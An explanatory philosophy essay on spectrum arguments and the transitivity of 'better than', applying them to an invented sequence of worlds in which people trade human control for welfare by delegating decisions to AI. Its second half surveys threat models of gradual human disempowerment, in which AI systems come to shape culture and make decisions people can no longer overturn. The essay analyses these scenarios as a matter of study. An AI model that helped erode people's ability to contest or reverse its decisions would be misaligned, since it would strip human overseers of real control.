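# Spectrum arguments and the transitivity of "better than" when each step of delegation to AI looks like an improvement

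## What is a spectrum argument?

A spectrum argument uses a series of outcomes in which each seems a little better than the one before, usually because a small loss of one good thing brings a large gain in another. Yet the last outcome seems worse than the first. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin built the best-known examples from pains of different strengths and lengths. They used these examples to challenge a principle that most ethicists and economists take for granted: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. The same pattern could arise wherever change comes in small steps that each look worth taking, including when people hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time.

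### Transitivity and cycles

The comparison at issue is "better, all things considered". A flat far from work may have lower rent but a worse commute than one nearby. It is better, all things considered, if it still comes out ahead once the tenant has given every relevant factor its due weight. In *Rethinking the Good*, an article that condenses his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin (2014) says that A is better than B when, from an impartial perspective and considering all the relevant factors, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable.

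A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" is not, since a friend's friend may be a stranger. If "better than" is transitive, then whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Many ordinary choices depend on the belief that "better than" is transitive. Temkin describes a buyer with seven cars on the shortlist who test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the better one with the next car, and has a winner after six comparisons. The method is sound only if no car dropped earlier is better than the winner, which transitivity guarantees. Transitivity is also an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, on which much of economics rests.

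The disputed claim is that "better than" is sometimes nontransitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Logicians call a relation "intransitive" only if it never carries over from A to C, as with "is the mother of", since your mother's mother is not your mother. Nobody thinks "better than" is like that, but Rachels and Temkin still write "intransitive", as does Carlson in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, after pointing out the difference in a footnote.

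A betterness cycle is a sequence in which each item is better than the one before, yet the first is better than the last. Rock, paper, scissors has this structure, with "beats" in place of "is better than". Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Nebel (2018) observes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that someone could hold that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is neither better nor worse than C.

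### The pain spectrum

Nebel gives a compact version of an example that he credits to Rachels. It has 26 experiences, one for each letter of the alphabet.

| Experience | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 2 years | slightly less intense than in A |
| C | 4 years | slightly less intense than in B |
| D | 8 years | slightly less intense than in C |
| … | … | … |
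| Y | 2^24 years (about 16.8 million) | mild |
| Z | 2^25 years (about 33.6 million) | slightly less intense than in Y |

The agony in A is the worst torture the reader can imagine, and the pain in Z is something like a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. Everything else is equal. The 26 lives are the same length, and the person living each one is unconscious for the rest of it, or in a state that is no better or worse than unconsciousness.

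Each experience in the table seems worse than the one above it. One year of agony seems better than two years of something almost as bad, those two years seem better than four years of something almost as bad again, and so on down to Z. But to many people Z, with its millions of years of hangnail, seems better than A. These judgements form an apparent betterness cycle, because each of the 25 steps up the table from Z to A seems to be an improvement, yet they end in torture.

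Nebel also gives a mirror-image version that uses pleasures. It starts with one year of extraordinary ecstasy, and each later item doubles the time while making the pleasure slightly weaker. Every step looks like an improvement, but the sequence ends with 2^25 years of mild pleasure, and many people would rather have the year of ecstasy.

The doubling is a simplification. In his dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) multiplies the duration by 100 at each step, so that B lasts 100 years, C lasts 10,000 and Z lasts 10^50. The larger factor makes the single steps very hard to dispute, since nobody would accept a hundredfold extension of severe pain for slight relief, but it leads to an endpoint that no one can picture. Perhaps for this reason, Rachels first presents a much more ordinary case. Nine headaches run from five minutes of agonizing migraine, through 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes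 and then 3, 6 and 12 hours, to a full day of a headache only slightly worse than being unconscious. Each is somewhat milder than the last and lasts at least twice as long. Whoever has one of the shorter headaches spends the rest of the day unconscious, so the wish to get back to normal life cannot affect the choice. Most of the migraine sufferers he talked to preferred the day-long headache to the five minutes. This evidence is anecdotal and comes without a count, but these people know severe headaches first-hand, and none of the durations is beyond human experience.

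Temkin reaches the same conflict by putting two questions to lecture audiences. One is whether it would be better for you or someone you love to suffer a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. The other is which of two lives, both perhaps very long, would be better. The first life has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of the most excruciating torture, after which a pill wipes out the memory and no damage remains. The second has sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture.

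At the lecture on which the article is based, all of the roughly forty people present chose the shorter, sharper pain, and all but one chose the sixteen bites. Temkin says thousands of people have heard these questions over the years. He estimates that over 95% choose the shorter, sharper pain and well over 95% choose the sixteen bites over the torture. If the same people answered both questions, at least 90% hold both views.

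These are a lecturer's impressions, not survey results, and lecture audiences don't represent people in general. Still, a fair amount of error would not overturn margins that wide. It is less clear what the small-difference question measures. Because the question doesn't specify the pain's intensity or duration, Temkin takes agreement with it as a sign that people accept a general truth about pain. They may, but they could also agree while thinking of torture and then disagree about some of the milder pains near the hangnail end of the spectrum. The audiences did not vote on each pair of neighboring steps in a full spectrum.

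### Why the judgments conflict

Take the pain spectrum from Z upwards, so that it runs in the direction of apparent improvement. Three claims are then in play. The first is transitivity. To it come the 25 step judgments, each to the effect that an item is better, all things considered, than the one before it. The third claim is the endpoint judgment, that the last item, A, is worse than the first, Z. The contradiction takes only patience:

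1. Y is better than Z. (step judgment)
2. X is better than Y. (step judgment)
3. So X is better than Z. (from 1 and 2, by transitivity)
4. W is better than X. (step judgment)
5. So W is better than Z. (from 3 and 4, by transitivity)
6. Going on in this way, after 24 uses of transitivity: A is better than Z.
7. But A is worse than Z. (endpoint judgment)

Lines 6 and 7 cannot both be true, given that nothing is both better and worse than the same thing. People rarely state this assumption because hardly anyone would give it up. In a review of *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut is open to doubts about transitivity but finds it hard to believe that this assumption has exceptions.

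A weaker endpoint judgment also produces the contradiction. Rachels mostly claims only that Z is *not worse* than A, which is enough to contradict line 6. A reader who cannot say whether a year of torture is worse than an eternity of hangnails, but denies that the torture is better, therefore faces the same problem.

The steps in a spectrum argument have to reach the mild pain, but a series of reductions can go on forever without doing so. Suppose extreme pain has intensity 10 and a hangnail has intensity 1. The levels 1 + 10/2, 1 + 10/3, 1 + 10/4 and so on keep falling but never reach 1. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected on these grounds in 2003 that Rachels and Temkin had produced a version of Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. Carlson shows that if every reduction is the same size, a finite number of them will cover the distance. He adds that people can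 tell apart only finitely many levels of pain in any case. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, avoids the problem by using a finite list of intensities from torture to hangnail, in which each differs from the next by a just perceptible amount. He also drops the fixed multiplier and requires only that for every slight reduction in intensity there is *some* longer duration that would make the milder pain worse overall.

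Spectrum arguments can look like the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. The sorites depends on each change being too small to matter, whereas each step in the pain spectrum changes two things in opposite directions, by amounts a person would notice, and the result is judged worse each time. Rachels defends his examples against the comparison on the ground that each change in them matters. Kraut adds that the usual answer to the paradox, that some single grain does divide heaps from non-heaps, gives no reason to doubt that a far longer pain is worse than a slightly sharper one. Nebel grants that the original spectrum arguments lack the simple form of a heap argument, but he suspects that they involve the same sort of vagueness, because "better" depends on several factors at once.

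The contradiction is not specific to pain. Kraut retells a case of Temkin's in which ten people have a crushing depression six days a week, fifty people have a slightly lighter one five days a week, and so on to an enormous population who feel "pretty down" once a month. He also mentions a version about political freedoms, in which the infringement shrinks a little at each step while the number of people affected grows. A spectrum argument requires two dimensions of value and a willingness to trade a little of one for a lot of the other.

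### Where the argument came from

According to Carlson, examples of roughly this structure go back at least to a 1936 article by the economist Roy Harrod, though Harrod did not conclude that betterness is non-transitive. The modern discussion starts with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and his Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. One can approach that conclusion along a spectrum by giving up a little quality of life at each step for a great many more lives. Pummer considers Parfit arguably the first to explore spectrum arguments seriously, and notes that Parfit never used them to argue against transitivity.

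Temkin took that further step. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), he examined another of Parfit's puzzles about population and argued that Parfit's assumptions seem to lead to a radical conclusion about "better than". The article set Rachels thinking. Temkin says that Rachels devised the first spectrum argument against transitivity in 1993, and that it was "entirely original". Rachels (1998) published it in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* as *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*. By then, Temkin had used the same type of example in print, drawing on earlier drafts of that paper.

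Kraut estimates that Temkin's 2012 book devotes at least half of its 616 pages to spectrum arguments. The book traces the conflict to what Temkin calls the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. For years Temkin had presented spectrum arguments as showing that "better than" is not transitive, but by 2012 he had come to consider that claim too strong. He now thinks they are impossibility arguments, in which transitivity is one of several premises that are each painful to give up.

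## Can delegation to AI be set out as a spectrum?

Delegating decisions to AI seems to involve the kind of exchange a spectrum needs, in which people give up a little of one good for a lot of another. People who let an AI system decide something may get a faster, cheaper or better decision, but they lose some of their say over it. If they repeat the exchange often enough, they could gain a lot and end up with no say.

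No one appears to have published a spectrum argument about delegation to AI. The closest work is *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, by using Temkin's cases to challenge the assumption that all possible futures fit on one transitive scale of welfare. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests whether AI models' own choices are transitive, which has no bearing on whether people should delegate choices to them. There is, however, a growing literature on how people might gradually lose influence to AI.

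### Losing influence in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. The loss would come from many ordinary decisions to use AI instead of a person.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions have served people tolerably well so far. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to do the work, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody was steering. AI that can do the work removes that need, and they think it weakens the steering too.

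In the economy, people have influence as workers, managers and customers. When a company replaces its employees with AI, the employees lose their pay and have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what they want. In culture, AI systems start to produce much of what people read and watch, and some people turn to them for company. People then have less influence over how culture changes, and some of the material may succeed by exploiting their weaknesses. In politics, governments have relied on their citizens' work for tax revenue. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say in government.

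This can happen without anyone wanting the result. A company automates a job because the machine is cheaper, and a ministry automates its paperwork because the queue gets shorter. The lay summary of *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference, adds that decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who don't. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes a similar process inside institutions. Once AI systems allocate resources at machine speed, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, and managers cut it. People get out of practice, which makes it harder for them to contest the next decision and easier to justify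 handing over more.

These arguments from incentives explain why each transfer would tempt whoever makes it, but they don't measure how much influence people have lost so far or how fast they are losing it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the same process, which they call "accumulated delegation", as one of several possible routes to catastrophe. People and institutions hand over consequential decisions because the automated systems seem more capable, efficient or reliable. Each decision to delegate could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Officials might keep their formal authority but lose their real influence.

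But delegation alone doesn't lead to permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate all the time and keep the power to change the rules, replace the delegate or take the job back. To be permanently disempowered, people must lose meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it, and each loss needs its own explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this could happen to people who are alive and materially prosperous, which is the combination a spectrum needs at its far end.

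### Would society go along with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would run so smoothly. He criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that both include feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out those that counteract the harm. In both scenarios, society moves towards disaster with little meaningful opposition, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI.

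Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is less likely than separate paths that branch, stall or reverse, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

His historical cases are weaker support than they seem. As he says, the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and mechanised weaving and threshing spread anyway. He also allows that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could largely follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He therefore gives reasons to think the far end of the spectrum is less likely, but doesn't estimate how much less.

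Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In their lay summary, they had already addressed why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop the process. People might notice and still fail, because pressure in one part of society spills into the others. For example, voters could try to protect jobs through the state, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail within one country, but it is a weaker answer to Jedlička's point about differences between countries.

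Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that because disempowerment would be gradual, people would understand it much better once it started and could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose all their power, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to fix the problem. This is a fair reason to expect some correction, but it assumes that people would still have enough influence to act on what they learn. A reader commenting on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* objected that the concentration of power so far has had little to do with AI. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that this seemed wrong for the last couple of years.

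A spectrum argument doesn't have to settle this dispute. In the pain spectrum, the puzzle arises from how people compare the experiences in a 25-step sequence from a hangnail to torture. The argument doesn't predict that anyone will go through the sequence. A delegation sequence can work in the same way even if no society would ever follow it to the end.

### The worlds W0 to W20

Here is an invented sequence of 21 worlds, each of which leaves slightly more decisions to AI than the one before. The figures are illustrative.

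| World | Welfare | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | 1 | 100 |
| W1 | 2 | 95 |
| W2 | 4 | 90 |
| W3 | 8 | 85 |
| … | … | … |
| W10 | 1,024 | 50 |
| … | … | … |
| W19 | 524,288 | 5 |
| W20 | 1,048,576 | 0 |

"Human control" means people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse consequential decisions. "Welfare" covers health, income, leisure, safety and the other things that make a life go well, except the value of having a say. Without that exception, the table would count part of the loss of control twice, in both the welfare and control columns. The same people live in every world, and everything else is equal.

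Each step doubles welfare and removes 5 points of control. There are 20 step judgments, from the judgment that W1 is all things considered better than W0 to the judgment that W20 is all things considered better than W19. The early ones are easy to accept. In W1, for example, everyone is twice as well off as in W0, and people still have nearly all of their control.

The endpoint judgment is that W20 is worse than W0. In W20 people live in extraordinary comfort, but they can't change anything of consequence. If the AI systems make a decision that people hate, nobody can overturn it or change the systems. Some readers would still choose W20, but anyone who thinks it is worse faces a contradiction, because if all the step judgments are true, 19 uses of transitivity lead to the conclusion that W20 is better than W0.

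A control score of 0 is an extreme assumption. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates several senses of disempowerment, and the most radical ones require AI systems to become extremely powerful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three of his mechanisms: AI systems may dominate people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. W20 is closest to the last, which Bales calls disenfranchisement, because its people are well provided for but have no part in deciding what happens next.

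### Four meanings of "improvement"

The contradiction depends on what it means to call each step an improvement. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide claims for housing benefit. Someone who calls this an improvement could mean at least four things:

- **Better in one respect.** The system handles claims faster or makes fewer mistakes.
- **Better for whoever delegates.** The housing office saves money, whatever happens to the claimants.
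- **Better in the short run.** The first few years go well, and the judgment leaves later years out.
- **Better, all things considered.** The new arrangement still comes out ahead once the judgment takes in the effects on claimants, the later years and the city's loss of control.

Only the last of these challenges transitivity. Someone who moves flat twenty times, each time to somewhere cheaper, may end up in a place that is worse than the first. The last flat is still the cheapest, as the transitivity of "cheaper than" requires, but how good a flat is depends on more than its rent.

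The AI sources mostly support the narrower readings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI assistants can disempower their users, describes a possible future in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient or more capable. Yet the teams' work may express values that the human workers would not have expressed without AI. If so, the change is an improvement in efficiency, but the paper's concern is whether it is an improvement overall.

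Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns what is better for whoever delegates. A company that automates does better than it would if it held out while its rivals automated. This doesn't show that the company is better off than it was before anyone automated, let alone that everyone is. A manager in W6 might choose AI because the alternative is bankruptcy, and still wish that the whole industry had stayed in W5. Harms to other people widen the gap between what is better for the company and what is better overall.

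The short-run reading also has support. In one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise at first and later collapse. Workers who look only at the rise would approve of each early step. In *Policy myopia*'s account of people getting out of practice, the savings also come first and the loss of skill shows up later.

None of these sources claims that every transfer is better, all things considered. Sienicki and Sienicki come closest when they say individual decisions could be reasonable, but a reasonable decision can still make things worse. The person making it may not know the long-run effects, or may have no better option because of what everyone else is doing. Kulveit and colleagues think the end result would be a catastrophe, and they can explain it without doubting transitivity. They can say that at least one transfer made the world worse, and that someone had a reason to make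 it anyway.

So the step judgments in the W0 to W20 sequence go further than anything in this literature. They hold only because, in the invented figures, every loss of control comes with an enormous gain.

### Where the comparison with pain breaks down

Delegation matches the pain spectrum least well in its gains. In the pain spectrum the doubling never stops, but the gains from real delegation may shrink. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first transfer still raises welfare from 1 to 2, but the second adds half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Welfare then never reaches 3. The tenth transfer takes the same 5 points of control as the first but adds only about 0.002 units. Most people would refuse it, so the puzzle would not arise.

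A company may automate a decision because doing so saves 1% and its rivals are about to do the same. Because of this competition, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue long after the gains have become too small to make up for the lost control.

Delegation may sometimes bring no gain. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also become worse off. Only relative disempowerment resembles the sequence in the table. In absolute disempowerment, people at some point start to lose both welfare and control, and nobody who could see this would call those steps improvements.

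Welfare is also harder to double than time. Two years is twice as long as one, and we can always imagine more years, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a life to be twice as good, let alone a million times as good. A delegation sequence could drop the fixed multiplier, as Pummer's pain spectrum does, and require only that each step increase welfare enough to make up for the loss of control. We would still have to assume that such gains exist at every step.

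Control is also difficult to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, which they say gives only a direction and is not calibrated. The scale also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A five-point loss could mean that everyone loses a little say over traffic lights, or that one group loses its say over the police. Losses of equal size on the scale therefore needn't be equally serious, and the last five points might matter far more than the first five. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* finds existing discussion of the subject "both diverse and divided", so there is no agreed measure to use instead.

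In the pain spectrum, whoever compares two experiences knows how strong each one is and how long it lasts, but people who delegate to AI may not notice what they are giving up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual disempowerment involves "subtle decreases in human control" that might go undetected until people have ceded their authority. Officials who approve a new system without seeing that it weakens their control have not judged that the gain is worth the loss, because they left the loss out of the comparison.

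For the sequence to work like the pain spectrum, each world must also include its whole future, with delegation reaching the stated level and going no further. Otherwise, a judgment about W7 is partly a judgment about later worlds, such as W20. In practice, a move from W6 to W7 might make W8 hard to resist, because people would have less power to refuse it. Someone might then oppose the move only because of where it leads, which wouldn't show that W7 is worse than W6 if delegation stopped there.

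Finally, one person must make all the comparisons by the same values. This is easy with headaches but may be hard with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and in their scenario AI increasingly shapes culture. People in W0 may care a great deal about governing themselves. People in W15, who grew up with books, news and friendships that came largely from AI systems, may hardly see the point. If the people in each world judge the next step by their own values, they could sincerely approve all 20 steps and still reach an endpoint that the people in W0 would hate.

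That would be alarming, but it wouldn't be a betterness cycle. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, Bob prefers coffee to cocoa, and Cleo prefers cocoa to tea, their preferences form a loop only when combined, and none of them has to give up transitivity. The pain spectrum is more surprising because the loop appears in the judgments of one person whose values stay the same.

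## Why do Temkin and Rachels think "better than" may not be transitive?

If one person with steady values ends up in a loop, something in how that person compares outcomes must allow it. Rachels grants that transitivity has "great conceptual, intuitive, and empirical appeal", but argues against it from examples. Temkin also tries to explain how a loop could arise. His explanation depends on whether each outcome has a fixed amount of goodness, or whether the things that count for and against it can change with the outcome we compare it with.

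### A score for every outcome

On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome. We can judge how good W7 is by looking at W7 alone and weighing its welfare, control, equality and justice against one another. The weighing may be complicated, since one good may matter more in the presence of another, but W7 is equally good whether we compare it with W6 or W20.

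Temkin suggests using a number to express how good an outcome is. The number might be 1,013 or, if goodness is imprecise, somewhere between 1,003 and 1,023. One outcome is better than another if its number is higher. "Better than" is then transitive, because "is a higher number than" is transitive.

Suppose each of the 21 invented worlds has a score of this kind. If all 20 step judgments are true, the score rises at every step, so W20 must score higher than W0. Anyone who accepts the Internal Aspects View in this form therefore has to give up the endpoint judgment or at least one step judgment, however they weigh control against welfare. If they held that the last 5 points of control matter a thousand times as much as the first 5, the last step might be a bad one, but there still wouldn't be a cycle.

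This is also why Temkin rejects the philosopher John Broome's claim that "better than" is transitive simply because of what the words mean. Temkin thinks it is transitive only if goodness has this structure.

### When the comparison changes what matters

On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, can depend on what we compare it with. A may then be better than B, and B better than C, on the factors that matter in each comparison. If different factors matter when we compare A with C, A may not be better than C.

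The clearest examples concern who exists. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, describes three possible worlds, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | never exists |
| Betty | never exists | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | never exists | 20 |

Suppose one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and a world can't be better or worse for a person who would not exist in the alternative. World A is then better than World B, because Alan is the only person in both and he has a welfare of 10 in A instead of 5. World B is better than World C, because Betty has 20 in B instead of 5. But World C is better than World A, because Chico has 20 in C instead of 5. Alan's welfare counts when we compare A with B but not when we compare A with C, because he doesn't exist in C.

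Temkin thinks something similar happens in spectrum arguments, although nobody's existence is at stake in them. When two pains are almost equally intense, people roughly multiply intensity by duration, and the shorter pain comes out better. When one pain would wreck a life and the other would hardly affect it, they judge by severity instead. He calls these two ways of thinking the First and Second Standard Views. In *Reply to Persson* (2014), he stresses that people apply the first only to neighbors on the spectrum and the second only to outcomes at opposite ends. Temkin calls a principle essentially comparative if it applies when we compare an outcome with one alternative but not with another.

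### The ten-step rule

The delegation sequence allows an exact version of this pattern. Like the figures for W0 to W20, the following rule is purely illustrative:

- If two worlds are at most ten steps apart, the one with more welfare is better.
- If two worlds are more than ten steps apart, the one with more human control is better.

Three worlds are enough for a betterness cycle:

| Comparison | Steps apart | What decides | Better world |
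|---|---|---|---|
| W0 and W10 | 10 | welfare (1 against 1,024) | W10 |
| W10 and W20 | 10 | welfare (1,024 against 1,048,576) | W20 |
| W0 and W20 | 20 | control (100 against 0) | W0 |

Under this rule, all 20 step judgments and the endpoint judgment are true. Someone who follows it doesn't have to find a bad step in the sequence or accept W20.

The rule produces a cycle at its cut-off. W10 is better than W0, and W11 is better than W10, but W11 is worse than W0, because W0 and W11 are eleven steps apart and so control decides between them. A limit of exactly ten steps is arbitrary, and a blurry limit would be easier to believe, but the cycle doesn't depend on blurriness. Muñoz makes this point about a rule of the same form for populations, in which total welfare decides between populations with a similar quality of life, and average welfare decides when the quality of life is very different.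 His rule has a sharp cut-off, and it still gives a cycle among the first, fiftieth and hundredth populations in his series.

People may reason this way about much smaller choices. In a case of Temkin's that Muñoz retells, a homeowner can do without a fireplace, buy a modest one for $800 or buy a better one for $1,100. The modest fireplace seems worth $800 and the better one seems worth another $300, yet $1,100 seems too much to pay for any fireplace.

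### What could justify the rule?

The ten-step rule ignores the loss of 50 points of control when we compare W0 with W10, but lets the loss of 100 points decide the comparison between W0 and W20. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain this difference. They can't appeal to who exists, as we could with Alan, Betty and Chico, because the same people live in every world of the sequence.

Rachels, drawing on Temkin, mentions a more promising kind of principle, on which a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind. A society that loses 5 points of control governs itself slightly less than before, but if it loses all 100 it no longer governs itself, and it seems odd to treat this as just a larger loss of the same kind.

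But a difference in kind could equally well support a fixed threshold. Suppose people govern themselves only if their control is at least 50. Suppose also that any world where people govern themselves is better than any world where they don't, and that higher welfare makes a world better among those on the same side of the threshold. From best to worst, the ranking is then W10, W9 and so on down to W0, followed by W20, W19 and so on down to W11. This ranking has no cycle and fits the endpoint judgment that W20 is worse than W0. It contradicts only one step judgment, because W11 is now worse than W10.

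Muñoz notes that a rule based on an absolute threshold keeps "better than" transitive, while a rule based on the size of the difference may not. A defender of the ten-step rule has to explain why the gap between two worlds should matter as well as where each one stands. The defender could fairly object that self-government fades gradually, so no point on the scale deserves to be the threshold, but this objection applies just as much to a limit of ten steps. The main support for the rule is that it reproduces the judgments many people would make about the pairs, but the dispute is about whether those judgments are right.

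Another, simpler explanation of why people attend to different things in different comparisons is that they are using different ways to detect the same quantity. In the draft paper *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, Bosco (2020) imagines someone comparing the volumes of objects without knowing any formula. For two square-based blocks of the same height, they compare the edges of the bases. For two objects made of the same material, they compare the weights, and for two waterproof objects, they compare how much water each displaces. The relevant facts change from pair to pair, yet "has a greater volume than" is transitive because each method detects volume.

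Welfare and control could likewise be rough guides to a single underlying goodness. If they are, one of them must give the wrong answer somewhere in the sequence. One such guide in Bosco's example is the rule that the block with the longer base edge is bigger. It works for two square-based blocks of equal height, but it can fail if one base is a square and the other a hexagon. Someone who had mostly compared square blocks might not notice. Still, the analogy doesn't prove that goodness is like volume. We have independent reasons to think an object has exactly one volume, but Temkin doubts that outcomes have a single amount of goodness that settles every comparison.

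### Can fixed values produce a cycle?

Muñoz accepts more of Temkin's picture than Bosco does, but he thinks that Temkin has misplaced the source of transitivity. Even if an outcome's value never changes, he argues, cycles are possible when that value has several dimensions. He imagines three philosophers with fixed marks:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
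| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up the marks puts Dina first, Ellie second and Fumi third. But if the better philosopher is whoever wins on most dimensions, Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. Muñoz uses this second method to show that fixed values guarantee transitivity only if they can also be ranked along one line. He doesn't recommend the method, which ignores the size of Dina's lead in depth.

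The ten-step rule fits his diagnosis. "Ten steps apart" just means that the worlds differ by 50 points of control. W10 has welfare of 1,024 and control of 50 in every comparison, but whether welfare or control decides the result depends on the alternative. Muñoz calls this "screening off", where a large enough difference on one dimension stops the other from affecting the overall result.

On this reading, control has the same value in every comparison, but it affects the verdict differently when we compare W0 with W20. Muñoz prefers this description because it allows W20's enormous welfare to remain a good thing about W20, even if that welfare can't make W20 better than W0.

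Temkin had left room for such a proposal in a note to his 2012 book, where he allowed that some other version of the Internal Aspects View might be compatible with nontransitivity. When the philosopher Ingmar Persson tried to develop one, Temkin replied that he couldn't make sense of it. He argued that if X and Z have different values, Y's value can't equal both, so X and Y can't be equally good if Y and Z are too. Muñoz finds this reply persuasive against Persson. But it relies on each outcome having a single value that we match against another's, and a rule that combines two dimensions doesn't compare outcomes that way.

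Temkin said he would welcome a successful version because it would make his doubts about transitivity harder to dismiss. For the same reason, Muñoz's argument does little to help defenders of transitivity. Besides claiming that the value of an outcome is fixed, they must show that welfare and control combine into a single score.

### Horta's defense of the Internal Aspects View

The philosopher Oscar Horta thinks spectrum arguments show that our intuitions are confused. In his paper *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014), he points out that Temkin's two Standard Views produce a cycle only when combined. The first, which trades intensity against duration, gives no reason to prefer the mild pain at one end of the spectrum to the torture at the other. The second, which puts severity first, gives no reason to prefer each pain to its slightly milder and much longer neighbor.

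The two halves of the ten-step rule work the same way. The welfare half never ranks W0 above W20, and the control half never ranks W1 above W0. Horta contrasts this with principles about who exists, like the one for Alan, Betty and Chico, which can produce a cycle on their own. He concludes that spectrum arguments show a conflict between two principles, and that our intuitions are "chaotic and inconsistent". On this view, we can keep the Internal Aspects View and distrust some of the intuitions.

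In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) argues that the two principles don't contradict each other, because they never apply to the same pair of outcomes and so can't conflict about any pair. He says that John can love Mary and Mary can love Tim, without contradiction, while John doesn't love Tim, because love isn't transitive. If "better than" isn't transitive either, the judgments about a spectrum are consistent too.

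Temkin is right that someone can hold all the judgments without contradiction by giving up transitivity, but his reply doesn't show that they should give it up. A person who is surer of transitivity than of the 20 judgments about individual steps could accept everything Temkin says about scope and still agree with Horta that one of the judgments must be wrong.

Horta also objects that giving up transitivity doesn't help anyone who has to choose from the whole spectrum. A person might, for example, set a limit on acceptable pain and choose an outcome M in the middle. M would then have to be better than both of its neighbors, L and N. But the reason for preferring M to N is that its pain is shorter and only slightly sharper, and the same reason applies to preferring L to M. Horta considers six such proposals and finds that dropping transitivity makes none of them easier to defend.

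Temkin largely agrees with Horta but doesn't see what follows. He wants to know the truth about which outcomes are better, and it may be that "Which is best?" has no answer of the kind we hoped for. That seems a sufficient reply if Horta's complaint is meant to show that "better than" is transitive. The complaint does remove one attraction of giving up transitivity, since people who hoped this would get rid of the puzzle are left with a different one.

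### Handfield on comparison-dependent value

"Better than" can still be transitive even if the goodness of an outcome depends on the alternatives. Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, suggests that we state the alternatives each time, by asking whether A is better than B *given a certain list of available options*. For any one list, the ranking may be transitive.

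Handfield thinks Temkin's examples don't test whether "better than" is transitive when the available options stay the same. They show that A is better than B and B is better than C given some options, and that A isn't better than C given others. In one of Temkin's population puzzles, for instance, each comparison assumes that only the two populations being compared are available. As far as Handfield knows, Temkin never says how the pairs compare when all three are available.

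In a footnote, Handfield discusses a related proposal by Alex Voorhoeve, on which an outcome becomes a different object of evaluation when its alternatives change. "W10 when the alternative is W0" and "W10 when the alternative is W20" would then be different objects. The apparent cycle would not be a real one, because the W10 that is better than W0 would not be the W10 that is worse than W20.

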